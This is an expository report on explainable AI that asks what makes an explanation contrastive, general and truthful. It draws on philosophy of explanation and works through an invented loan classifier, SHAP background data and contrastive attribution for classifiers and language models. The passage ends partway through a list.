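# Contrastiveness, generality and truthfulness: what makes an explanation of an AI model good

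## What is being explained, and where the three properties come from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that builds methods for telling people why an AI model produced a given output. Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, so users need a standard for choosing between them. Three properties recur in the standards researchers have proposed. An explanation is contrastive if it says why the model gave one output rather than another. It is general to the extent that it applies to many and varied cases. It is truthful if it agrees with how the model behaves or computes. Philosophers and psychologists studied versions of all three in the explanations people give one another well before anyone applied them to AI.

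### Classifiers, features and scores

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. It works from input features, which are measured quantities that describe the case. A simple project may use one feature and a sophisticated one millions, according to Google's introductory material on machine learning. Many classifiers compute a score for each possible output (called a logit in neural networks) and choose the output with the highest score. A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum, multiplying every feature by a fixed weight and adding up the products and a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of past cases.

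One small linear classifier, invented for the purpose, will supply the worked numbers from here on. It decides loan applications from two features. The first, i, is the applicant's income, in units of 10,000 euros above or below the average. The second, m, is the number of missed payments, also counted from the average. The model has three possible outputs, with these scores:

- approve = 4 + 2i − m
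- refer to a human = 2 − 2m
- reject = m

For example, an applicant who earns 20,000 euros less than average and has missed one more payment than average has i = −2 and m = 1. The model gives approve a score of −1, refer 0 and reject 1, so it rejects the application.

The loan model is useful here because people can understand it without a special method. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that in a linear model with a few understandable features, each feature contributes exactly its weight times its value. A reader can therefore check any proposed explanation of the loan model against the three formulas. Large models cannot be checked by eye in this way. In the *Methods Overview* chapter of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar writes that people have no chance of following a neural network's exact path from input to output,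 because a single prediction can take millions of multiplications.

### Why an output may need explaining

A model can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading the questioner's body language. Molnar describes several cases in the chapter *Introduction*, including a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs and a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered performance on the test data, so the usual accuracy figures could not have revealed it.

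In a more troubling medical case from the chapter *Goals of Interpretability*, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals gave asthma patients antibiotics earlier and more aggressively. But the model had no features that described the later treatment, so it used asthma itself as a sign of low risk. The researchers found this only because they could read the model.

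Finding faults of this kind is one goal of explanation. Molnar adds two more, discovering something about the data and justifying a model or a prediction to other people. The rejected loan applicant's case falls under justification, because someone who wants to contest a rejection needs to know what it was based on. An engineer looking for faults may need a quite different explanation of the same output. Molnar concedes that researchers who propose new methods, Molnar included, rarely discuss which goal the methods serve.

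Not every output needs an explanation, and the need depends on who is asking. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss the machine sorting of postal codes, a well-tested system, and few people outside the post office care how it works. They add that the developers who maintain it may still want explanations when something goes wrong.

### Kinds of explanation

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes an AI explanation as information about what influences a model's decision. This description is broad enough to cover several quite different things.

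A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For the rejected applicant, it would consist of two numbers, one for income and one for missed payments. Two well-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). LIME creates variants of the original case by switching features on and off, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to these outputs, weighting each variant according to its distance from the original. SHAP computes Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a payout fairly among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched on, taken over the possible combinations of the other features.

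*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) uses a loan decision to illustrate the problem of switching off a feature such as a salary. You can delete a word from a document, but a loan model accepts only valid salaries, so the method has to compare the applicant's salary with some other salary, and it is unclear which. In the loan model above, the average applicant is a natural choice, since i and m are both distances from the average. The Shapley value of a feature for any one score is then its weight times its value.

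A rule gives conditions under which the model produces a certain output, such as "if income is below this level and missed payments are above that one, the model rejects the application". The best-known method of this kind searches for anchors, which are small sets of feature values that keep the output the same however the other features change. Unlike a list of attribution numbers, a rule specifies which inputs it applies to.

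A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have changed the model's output. A bank might tell a rejected applicant how much more income would have led to approval. An early method, by Martens and Provost in 2013, looked for the words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it as pornographic. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who had proposed their own counterfactual method, favour counterfactual explanations because a computer can work out the alternative case exactly, without approximating the model. They say the main weakness is that the method returns a single alternative, which may have nothing to do with what the applicant wanted to know.

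A simple substitute model, usually called a surrogate model, is a readable model, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, that is fitted to the outputs of the complex model and studied in its place. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these substitutes to Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Whoever builds one has to trade off simplicity, accuracy and the range of cases it covers. An expert who knows where the substitute is inaccurate can learn a lot from it, but a lay person who mistakes it for the model itself may be badly misled. The categories overlap, since LIME's linear model is also a substitute, fitted around a single case.

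A language model can also give its own account of an answer in words. Mucsányi and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model a few problems with the reasoning worked out. The model then writes out reasoning for the next problem, and can get right an answer that it otherwise gets wrong. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, so it is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer, even though it looks like an explanation.

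Explanations can also be local, concerning one output, or global, concerning the model's behaviour as a whole. Attributions, anchors and counterfactual explanations are local in their basic form, while a substitute model can be either. Someone who knows why the loan model rejected one applicant may still not know how it treats applicants in general. The three formulas are a complete global explanation of the loan model. Such complete explanations are usually unavailable for deep neural networks, and global methods mostly describe how features affect the outputs on average.

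### How the lists of properties arose

Work on explanation goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. It slowed, then picked up again with machine learning, and Molnar dates the field's rapid growth to around 2015. New methods appeared quickly, but there was no agreed idea of what makes an explanation good. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argued that most researchers were relying on their own intuition. On this view, people who understand a model very well are badly placed to judge what a lay user will find helpful. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a small check by Miller and others, which found that no paper on a curated explainable AI reading list drew on social-science research about explanation.

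Miller's remedy was to survey that research, covering more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The survey appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2019 and is usually cited as Miller (2019). It has four main findings about everyday explanation. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, they select one or two causes from many, they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and they fit their explanations to the listener as part of a conversation. Miller calls the outcome that happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. In one of the survey's examples, a person asks why a program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. The spider is the fact, the beetle is the foil, and the answer is that the creature has eight legs, whereas beetles have six.

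Contrast is the only one of the three properties among Miller's main findings. Generality and truth appear later, among the criteria people use to judge explanations they already have. Miller takes generality from the philosopher Paul Thagard, whose theory of explanatory coherence holds that, other things being equal, an explanation is better if it cites fewer causes and explains more events.

Miller gives truth only limited weight. An explanation has to be true or likely, but the most likely cause need not make the best explanation. For example, faulty seals explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, although oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals were only a likely one. Miller's condition also allows facts that are merely "considered likely by the explainee", the recipient of the explanation. This may be enough for conversation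 between people with shared background knowledge, but it is too weak for AI, where the recipient often knows little about the model and can easily find a false account likely.

A larger gap in the argument is that the survey's evidence mostly concerns people explaining events and human actions to one another. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the same preferences carry over to explanations of software, since people tend to treat artificial agents as somewhat human, but the older studies did not test this.

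Molnar turned the survey into advice for practitioners in *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the textbook. Its recommendations, one for each property, are to give one to three reasons, to find out what the recipient is comparing the output with, and to measure generality by the share of cases to which the explanation applies. According to the chapter, this advice does not apply to people who are debugging a model or are legally required to list every influence on a decision, because they need all the causes.

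In the entry on truthfulness, Molnar writes that if a second balcony raises the predicted price of one house, it should do the same for other houses, or at least for similar ones. This conflates truthfulness with generality, because a statement about the balcony could be true of the model's output for one house and false for the house next door.

Mucsányi and colleagues list seven properties, the first of which is truthfulness, which they call soundness, faithfulness or correctness. They consider the other six just as important. An explanation is truthful when it identifies the causes the model used. If a model labels an image "bird" and the explanation points to a patch that did not contribute to the label, the explanation is not truthful, however sensible the patch looks. Molnar holds that for human recipients truthfulness matters less than selection, contrast and social fit. The two textbooks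 conflict less than they seem to, because Molnar is describing what lay people prefer, while Mucsányi and colleagues have in mind experts, such as a doctor who wants the system's actual reasoning rather than a likely story.

Those other properties, which appear in one or both textbooks, include being selected (giving a few causes instead of all of them), social (fitted to the recipient), simple, and consistent with what the recipient already believes. Except for simplicity, which a researcher can measure by counting, they depend mostly on the recipient. Once someone has chosen the foil, a researcher can check contrastiveness, generality and truthfulness largely against the model itself.

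In this report, "truthfulness" always means truth to the model, which technical papers mostly call "faithfulness". *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) instead uses "truthfulness" for agreement with external facts, and "plausibility" for whether an explanation makes sense to the user. For example, a bank could correctly tell an applicant that people who miss payments default more often. If the model did not use missed payments, this would be an untruthful explanation of the model, though many applicants would still find it plausible.

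The lists have spread widely. The citation index Scinapse shows more than 2,700 citations of Miller, and Molnar reports that researchers have cited the textbook thousands of times. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), the list of what makes an explanation effective opens with "Contrastive, Causal & Truthful". However, in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe properties such as contrast and selection as widely accepted, but the findings of existing studies as inconsistent.

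## Why an explanation needs a contrast

Miller shows that the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean several things, depending on the alternative the person asking has in mind. They may want to know why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth rather than Michael opened it. Each version has the same fact but a different foil, the alternative that did not occur. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is just as good a reason for doing that.

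The loan model behaves the same way. For the rejected applicant (i = −2, m = 1), approve scored −1, refer 0 and reject 1. With an average income (i = 0), the scores would have been 3, 0 and 1, and the model would have approved the loan. With the same low income but an average number of missed payments (m = 0), the scores would have been 0, 2 and 0, and the model would have referred the application to a human. So low income is a good answer to "why reject rather than approve?", and the missed payments are the answer to "why reject rather than refer?". Income doesn't affect the choice between rejecting and referring, because i appears only in the formula for approve.

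People often leave the foil unstated, and the listener may infer the wrong one. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells a story in which a priest asks the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading a good life.

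### Van Fraassen's contrast class

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) holds in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to start with what such questions mean. A why-question has a topic, the proposition for which the questioner wants a reason, and a contrast class, the set of alternatives with which the questioner is comparing the topic. In "Why is this conductor warped?", the topic is that the conductor is warped. As Shan explains in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, every why-question on van Fraassen's account asks why the topic is true rather than one of the other alternatives in the contrast class.

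Van Fraassen's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the contrast class contains other things Adam could have done with the apple, such as throwing it away, "because he was hungry" is a possible answer. If it contains other fruits Adam could have eaten, his hunger doesn't explain why he chose the apple. If it contains others who could have eaten the apple, such as Satan, Adam's hunger is an answer only if Satan was not hungry.

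A contrast class can contain one foil or several. For the loan model, it might contain only reject and approve, or all three outputs. A why-question also has presuppositions, which van Fraassen defines as whatever all its direct answers imply. Asking why the model rejected an application presupposes that it did, so if the model had referred the application instead, the person asking would need a correction rather than an explanation.

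This theory makes explanation depend heavily on context. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the same book, van Fraassen calls the term "explains" "radically context-dependent". Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that this allows too much, because context could then determine which facts may count as an answer, as well as which question someone is asking. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) takes a middle position on machine learning, in which the person asking may choose the contrast but the model determines which inputs would have changed the output. For example, an applicant who asks about referral cannot make income relevant to it.

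### Lipton's difference condition

A contrast class clarifies what someone is asking, but not what a good answer must contain. For that, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the Difference Condition, which Miller quotes in a later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no "corresponding event in the history of not-Q", meaning the course of events in which Q, the foil, did not happen.

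In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of two men, Smith and Jones. Only Smith contracted paresis, a paralysis that results from untreated syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain this difference, even though it is still a cause of his paresis. A drought may explain why India had a famine in one year rather than in other years, but it can't explain why the famine occurred in India rather than in another country that also suffered a drought.

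Lipton reached this condition by rejecting two simpler accounts. On one, which Lipton links to Dennis Temple, we explain a contrast by explaining the fact and then pointing out that it ruled out the foil. This fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too. The account also implies that an explanation that works for one incompatible foil works for all of them, and the loan model is a counterexample.

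David Lewis gives the other account in *Causal Explanation*, which holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. To answer a contrastive question, Lewis requires a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains this, but his wish to be near good friends does not, because he had good friends at Oxford too. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice, yet it would still meet Lewis's requirement, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. The Difference Condition correctly rules out the Monash invitation in this case, because Oxford made a corresponding one.

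Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. It does not define "corresponding", so it does not rule out irrelevant absences, such as the fact that Cambridge did not invite Lewis either. When there are several differences, it also does not specify how much of the outcome to attribute to each. In the loan example, low income and the missed payment both count against approval. Returning missed payments to the average would tie approve and reject at 0, while returning income to the average would put approve two points ahead.

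A further difficulty, which matters more for AI, is that the condition works best when there are two actual cases to compare, like Smith and Jones. When someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one thermometer. A single loan rejection is similar, since the approval never happened and has no history. Lipton says that ideally we would compare Smith with Smith himself, in a world where he stayed healthy, and that we use Jones because we can't observe that world. This is much less of an obstacle with an AI model, because anyone who can run the model can enter the same application again with one feature changed.

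### Foils and counterfactuals

Running the model on a changed application tests a counterfactual, which Miller warns against confusing with the foil. On a common account of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. To test this, you imagine a counterfactual case without the cause and see whether the outcome changes. The counterfactual is an alternative to the cause, whereas the foil is an alternative to the outcome. In Elizabeth's case, not being hot is a counterfactual and leaving the door closed is a foil. In the loan case, an average income is a counterfactual and approval is a foil.

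The foil determines the question, and counterfactuals help answer it by showing which changes in the causes would have produced the foil. The terms are easy to confuse because some psychologists call the foil the counterfactual case, and *Contrastive Explanation* uses "counterfactual" for why-questions whose foil is hypothetical. In AI, a counterfactual explanation includes both a counterfactual, which is a changed input, and a foil, which is the different output it leads to. That foil may not be the one the person asking had in mind. If the applicant wants to know why the model did not approve the loan, it is correct to say that the model would have referred the case if there had been fewer missed payments, but this doesn't answer the question.

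### The argument for contrast

Miller thinks the need for a contrast should be uncontroversial once we consider when people ask for explanations. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. People ask why when something surprises them.
2. Someone who is surprised expected a different outcome, which is the foil.
3. A useful answer cites what made the difference between the two outcomes.
4. So explanations should be contrastive.

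Psychology studies offer some support for the claim about surprise, suggesting that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. But Miller's own list of reasons for asking also includes curiosity and examination, as when a teacher asks a student to explain something the teacher already understands. A loan applicant may fully expect a rejection and still want the reasons so they can contest it, and an auditor has to check unsurprising decisions too.

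We can't always infer a foil from a person's surprise at a fact, because they may not have expected anything very definite in its place. If a classifier has only two outputs, there is only one possible foil. But if it can approve, reject or refer an application, an applicant who is surprised by a rejection may never have thought about whether approval or referral was more likely.

Lipton gives a reason for choosing a definite foil anyway. Asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened, which is usually very vague. For example, a runner, Johnson, could have lost a race in countless ways, including through changes in any of the other runners. Asking why Johnson rather than Christie won narrows the question. If the foil is an actual case, such as Jones, it also holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities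 the questioner does not know about. So a foil is useful even when surprise does not supply one, though someone then has to choose it.

The claim that a useful answer cites the difference is the best supported of the three. Hilton (1991) discusses the American decision to drop the bomb on Japan. The war was a necessary condition for the decision but does not explain it, because the two countries would also have been at war if the United States had not dropped the bomb. Lipton's example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete account of the causes may be little help to the owner, because many of them also make the car run, and removing one might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to lead to the fault.

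The conclusion is still too broad. The argument shows that a contrastive answer is usually the right one for someone who expected or wanted a particular different outcome. That describes many people affected by AI decisions, but not everyone who asks why.

### Why a contrastive answer is easier

Lipton adds that contrastive explanations are often easier to give, because they don't need to list every cause. In an example that Gijsbers quotes, Lipton went to see *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also showing. A preference for contemporary plays explains why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why Lipton saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain going out at all. Miller applies the same idea to the program that tells spiders from beetles. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, even though bees and flies also have six legs. A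 full explanation of the label would also have to mention eyes, wings and stingers.

Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". The cited cause is enough to produce the outcome given everything the two cases share, but not by itself. The missed payment explains why the loan model rejected the application rather than referring it, without any mention of income.

A contrast can make a question easier to answer, but the answer may still be long. Gijsbers imagines seeing a colleague fall past an office window and asking why the colleague is falling rather than safely inside. The factors that made a difference go back through the colleague's whole life and include the absence of any angels willing to help. A question about an AI model's own computation has a limited number of possible answers, because the explanation can stop at the inputs and the model. But in a large neural network, very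 many features may have contributed to the difference between two outputs, and someone still has to select among them.

### Questions without a foil

Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber with one non-contrastive type, the plain-fact question, and three contrastive types, named after properties, objects and times:

| Type | Form | Loan example |
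|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does a have property P? | Why did the model reject Anna? |
| P-contrast | Why does a have P rather than Q? | Why did the model reject Anna rather than approve her? |
| O-contrast | Why does a have P, while b has Q? | Why did the model reject Anna but approve Ben? |
| T-contrast | Why does a have P now, but Q at another time? | Why did the model reject Anna in May after approving her in January? |

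According to Van Bouwel and Weber, people typically ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when they observe something unexpected. They say the answer to a plain-fact question should follow an unbroken chain of causes over time. If they are right, the argument from surprise does not apply to plain-fact questions.

The contrastive types also differ in whether the two outcomes exclude each other. Anna could not have been both rejected and approved, but Anna's rejection and Ben's approval both happened. Lipton thinks that someone who compares Anna with Ben usually wants to know what would have had to be different about Anna, and uses Ben to make that question more definite. Gijsbers regards the two kinds of contrast as very different and considers only outcomes that exclude each other.

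Those who think every why-question is contrastive usually reply that a plain-fact question, "Why P?", is short for "Why P rather than not-P?" Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick suggested that someone could ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it burned green rather than red. On the standard reply, this person is asking why there was a green flame rather than no green flame.

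This reply lets contrastivists keep the claim that every why-question has a foil, but for plain-fact questions they lose the main practical benefit of having one. Gijsbers points out that a foil is useful because it lets the explainer ignore some of the causes, and that the foil not-P rules none of them out. Not-P covers every way in which P could have failed to happen, so the answer must include everything that made a difference to P. For example, the foil in "Why did the model reject the application rather than not reject it?" includes both approval and referral, so the explanation has to cover both income and missed payments, the model's only features. In a model with millions of features, this would bring back the unmanageable list of causes that the foil was supposed to make unnecessary.

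### Whether "P rather than Q" means "P and not Q"

Philosophers who disagree have tried to show that contrastive questions are equivalent to questions without a contrast. The simplest proposal, from Temple and Carroll, is that explaining "P rather than Q" is the same as explaining "P and not Q". On this view, you explain why P happened and why Q did not.

Shan objects that when P and Q exclude each other, "P and not Q" adds nothing to P, so an explanation of P ought to be enough. Winning a majority of the electoral votes explains why Donald Trump became president after the 2016 election. But it would not satisfy someone who asked why Trump rather than Hillary Clinton became president, because they want to know why Trump rather than Clinton won the majority. In the loan example, an explanation of P includes too much. A full explanation of the rejection must mention income, since the model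 would have approved the loan if the applicant had an average income. But income has no bearing on why the model rejected the application rather than referring it, so explaining "reject rather than refer" does not include explaining "reject".

David-Hillel Ruben's version adds that P must have prevented Q, but it fails for Smith and Jones in the same way as Temple's account. Christopher Hitchcock's version is more successful. It explains P rather than Q by explaining P on the assumption that one of the two happened. If we assume that the model either rejected the application or referred it, the missed payment is enough to explain the rejection. Shan doubts that this is still a non-contrastive explanation, because the assumption now includes the foil.

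Gijsbers concludes that the two sides no longer disagree about anything substantial. A contrastive explanation is a fragment of the full explanation of P, which combines all the contrastive ones. The two sides now disagree only about which of these to call an "explanation". This seems right, so people who judge explanations of AI models do not have to take a side, but they do need to check that the fragment they have been given answers their question.

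### Contrasts in models and data

Räz argues that not all explanations of machine learning are contrastive. The main example is a person who asks why they got a certain prediction, without naming an alternative. If the person is asking only about the function that turns inputs into outputs, and the function is simple enough, Räz argues that a description of it is a full answer. This responds to the possible objection that nobody could fully answer such an open question, because the answer would have to cover the whole history that led to the prediction.

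The loan model is simple enough that its three formulas and the applicant's two features are all we need to answer the open question. The formulas also imply what would have happened with any other inputs. Räz notes that a global explanation of this kind makes contrastive ones superfluous. Gijsbers could reply that the formulas are just all the contrastive explanations combined, but Räz's point would stand, since nobody had to choose a foil to give the formulas. The objection is weaker for complex models. Räz accepts that people may be unable to grasp the whole function of such a model and may have to make do with approximations or particular counterfactual cases.

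A more practical worry is that a foil can exclude what needs explaining. An applicant who asks which changes to the application would have led to approval takes the model for granted, but the model may be at fault. Suppose we leave the applicant's features alone and change the constant in the formula for approve from 4 to 7. Approve now scores 2, refer 0 and reject 1, so the model approves the loan. "Why does the bank use 4 rather than 7?" is also a contrastive question, but here the bank has to justify itself. Räz gives a real version of this challenge, based on work by Cynthia Rudin. In some settings, a model that nobody can understand performs no better than a readable one, and this alone may be reason enough to contest its decisions.

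People can also ask contrastive questions about the training data, the training procedure or the decision to use a model at all. Researchers ask them about whole classes of models, for example why deep neural networks do well on new data rather than overfitting (fitting the peculiarities of their training data too closely). These examples count against the assumption that the contrast must be between two outputs of one fixed model, but not against the value of contrast itself. Räz prefers the open question for some purposes. It is less focused but leaves all of these contrasts available.

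## How methods answer why X rather than Y

An ordinary feature attribution explains one score at a time. The reject score is m, so for the rejected applicant (i = −2, m = 1), an attribution to that score gives missed payments +1 and income 0, relative to the average applicant. But the model would have approved the same application at an average income, because a low income lowers the approve score. An attribution to the reject score leaves this effect out, so anyone who saw only that attribution would wrongly conclude that income had nothing to do with the rejection.

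To answer a contrastive question, we can attribute the difference between the fact's score and the foil's score instead. Subtracting the formulas gives:

- reject − refer = m − (2 − 2m) = 3m − 2
- reject − approve = m − (4 + 2i − m) = 2m − 2i − 4

Each feature still contributes its weight times its value:

| Quantity explained | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Reject score alone | 0 | +1 |
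| Reject rather than refer | 0 | +3 |
| Reject rather than approve | +4 | +2 |

The numbers in each row add up to the change in that quantity between the average applicant and this one. For example, reject is 4 points behind approve for the average applicant and 2 points ahead for this one. Income accounts for 4 points of this 6-point change and the missed payment for the other 2.

### Why score differences are better defined

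A classifier chooses the highest score, so only the differences between scores affect its decision. Suppose we subtract m from all three formulas. Approve becomes 4 + 2i − 2m, refer becomes 2 − 3m and reject becomes 0. The new model makes the same decisions as the old one, but an attribution of the reject score now gives 0 for both features. No test of the models' behaviour could favour one attribution of the reject score over the other. The attributions of the score differences are the same in both models.

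The same holds for neural networks that turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Adding the same quantity to every score multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a numerical check in which a random ten-class classifier was rewritten in 100 equivalent ways, each combining a common shift of the scores with a change of coordinates in the hidden layer. Over 1,000 inputs, no probability changed by more than rounding error.

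In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out that the same arbitrary function of the input can be added to every class score without changing the classifier's decisions. An attribution based on the gradient of one score (how fast the score changes as each input changes) can therefore take any form. They concluded that single scores are "meaningless on their own", although a large share of research on image classifiers had explained single scores. The resulting maps still often look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that this is because a single score also carries information about what inputs of that class typically look like. If so, the map may describe a typical bird rather than what made the model choose "bird" over the other labels.

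Explaining a probability also avoids the problem, because a probability already depends on every score. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-examined a method of this kind, which amounts to a weighted contrast with all the other outputs. With softmax, the loan model gives the rejected applicant probabilities of about 0.67 for reject, 0.24 for refer and 0.09 for approve. A gradient of the reject probability would put 73% of its weight on the contrast with refer and 27% on the contrast with approve. The user doesn't have to choose a foil, but the explanation mixes the reasons for reject rather than refer with the different reasons for reject rather than approve.

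Subtraction is one of many ways to combine two attributions, and recent work gives a reason to prefer it. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, studied networks of arguments that support or attack one another with numerical strengths. They proved that, for the usual kinds of attribution, subtraction is the only way of combining two separate attributions that meets three conditions:

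- Antisymmetry: swapping the fact and the foil reverses the sign.
- Calibration: if a feature contributes nothing to the foil, its contrastive contribution equals its contribution to the fact.
- Additivity: the contrast between A and C is the contrast between A and B plus the contrast between B and C.

The proof concerns argument networks, but we can check additivity in the loan model. "Refer rather than approve" gives income +4 and missed payments −1. Adding these to the row for "reject rather than refer" gives +4 and +2, which matches the row for "reject rather than approve". Additivity also saves computation. With 50 possible outputs there are 1,225 contrasts, but 49 are enough to work out the rest.

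### SHAP's background data as an unstated contrast

A score difference makes the foil explicit, but SHAP also makes a comparison that users often don't see. It removes a feature by replacing its value with values from a set of other cases, called the background data. The attributions then explain why this case's score differs from the scores of the background cases.

The table above uses the average applicant, whom the model would approve, as the background. Suppose the background is instead applicants with the same low income as the rejected applicant but an average number of missed payments (i = −2, m = 0). The model refers these applicants. The attribution for "reject rather than approve" is now 0 for income, because the comparison applicants earn just as little, and +2 for missed payments. Both attributions are correct, but they answer questions about different comparisons.

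A mixed background may answer neither question. If half the background cases are average applicants and half are these low earners, income gets +2, the average of +4 and 0. In a linear model, this is the same as comparing the applicant with one person who earns 10,000 euros below average. In a nonlinear model, the average may not match a comparison with any one person.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, warn that the foil a reader assumes may not be the one an explanation entails. Readers can also be wrong about the background data in a SHAP chart. A rejected loan applicant may assume that the chart compares them with people who got loans, when the bank drew the background from all applicants or from a convenient sample of the training data. Approved applicants are the natural background for explaining why others got loans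 and this applicant did not. Explaining how this applicant differs from other rejected applicants requires a different background. The bank should state on the chart which background it used.

### Questions about one case and about two

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* formally models two kinds of question. "Rather than" questions are about a single case, such as why an applicant did not get a different outcome, while "but" questions compare two cases, such as two applicants with different outcomes. The two cases in a "but" question can also involve different models, for example when the same application gets a different result after the bank retrains its model.

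The formal model uses structural equations, which determine the value of each variable from the values of others. To test a cause, we override a variable's value and recalculate. Following Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, Miller counts a set of values as an actual cause of an outcome if three things are true. The values and the outcome both occurred, changing those values while holding certain others fixed would have prevented the outcome, and the set contains nothing unnecessary. For a "rather than" question, a contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables, one actual and one hypothetical, that meets five conditions:

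1. The actual setting is at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the other setting is at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. The two settings have no values in common.
5. Adding further variables would break one of the other conditions.

The fourth condition is Miller's version of Lipton's difference condition. In the paper's example, a program labels an image a bee rather than a fly. Having six legs is a cause of the label "bee", since the program would not have given a creature with eight legs that label. But flies also have six legs, so the number of legs doesn't explain why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly". The stinger, which flies lack, and the four wings, where flies have two, do explain it.

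Read literally, the definition is less selective with numerical features. An example from the loan model is the pair "income 20,000 below average, income 30,000 below average" as an explanation of "reject rather than refer". The applicant's actual income, 20,000 below average, is a cause of the rejection because an average income would have led to approval. In a case with no excess missed payments, an income 30,000 below average would be a cause of referral for the same reason. The pair therefore meets all five conditions, although lowering the applicant's income would not help turn the rejection into a referral. Subtracting the scores avoids this problem because income cancels out.

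*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps shared causes in the answer. For a question about two cases, its framework outputs three statements: one true of the first case, a contrasting one true of the second, and a context that both share. Each of the first two statements, combined with the context, must guarantee the outcome in its own case. The framework selects the shortest answer overall, breaking ties in favor of the one that puts the most into the shared context.

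Suppose the model rejects Anna (i = −2, m = 1) and refers Ben (i = −2, m = 0). The contrasting statements are that Anna has one more missed payment than average and Ben has the average number. The shared context is that both earn 20,000 euros below average. The explanation should include their income, even though it is the same, because the model would have approved both at an average income. Stating it separately prevents the reader from mistaking it for a difference.

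The drawback is that answers can take a lot of computation to find. For formulas in propositional logic, Geibinger and colleagues proved that finding the shortest answer belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than the standard hard problems known as NP-complete. Geibinger and colleagues also demonstrated a prototype on three case studies.

Comparing two real cases does not guarantee a short explanation either. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes a method for a network that tells teapots from vases. For a given teapot, the method finds the most similar vase in the test images, extracts the visual concepts the network used for each, and keeps those that occur in only one of the two. A person would probably mention only the spout, but the median explanation contained about 17 concepts even among the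 most relevant ones, and about 100 among the least relevant.

### Contrast inside language and speech models

A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities, so an explanation of a single token has to cover its grammar, meaning and tone at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates this with GPT-2, which completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives most of the credit to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but little else. A contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when explaining why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

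They adapted three existing attribution methods by replacing the model's output for the chosen token with the difference between its outputs for that token and the foil:

- Gradient norm measures how sensitive the difference is to each input token, without showing which of the two outputs the token favours.
- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the token, so it does show a direction.
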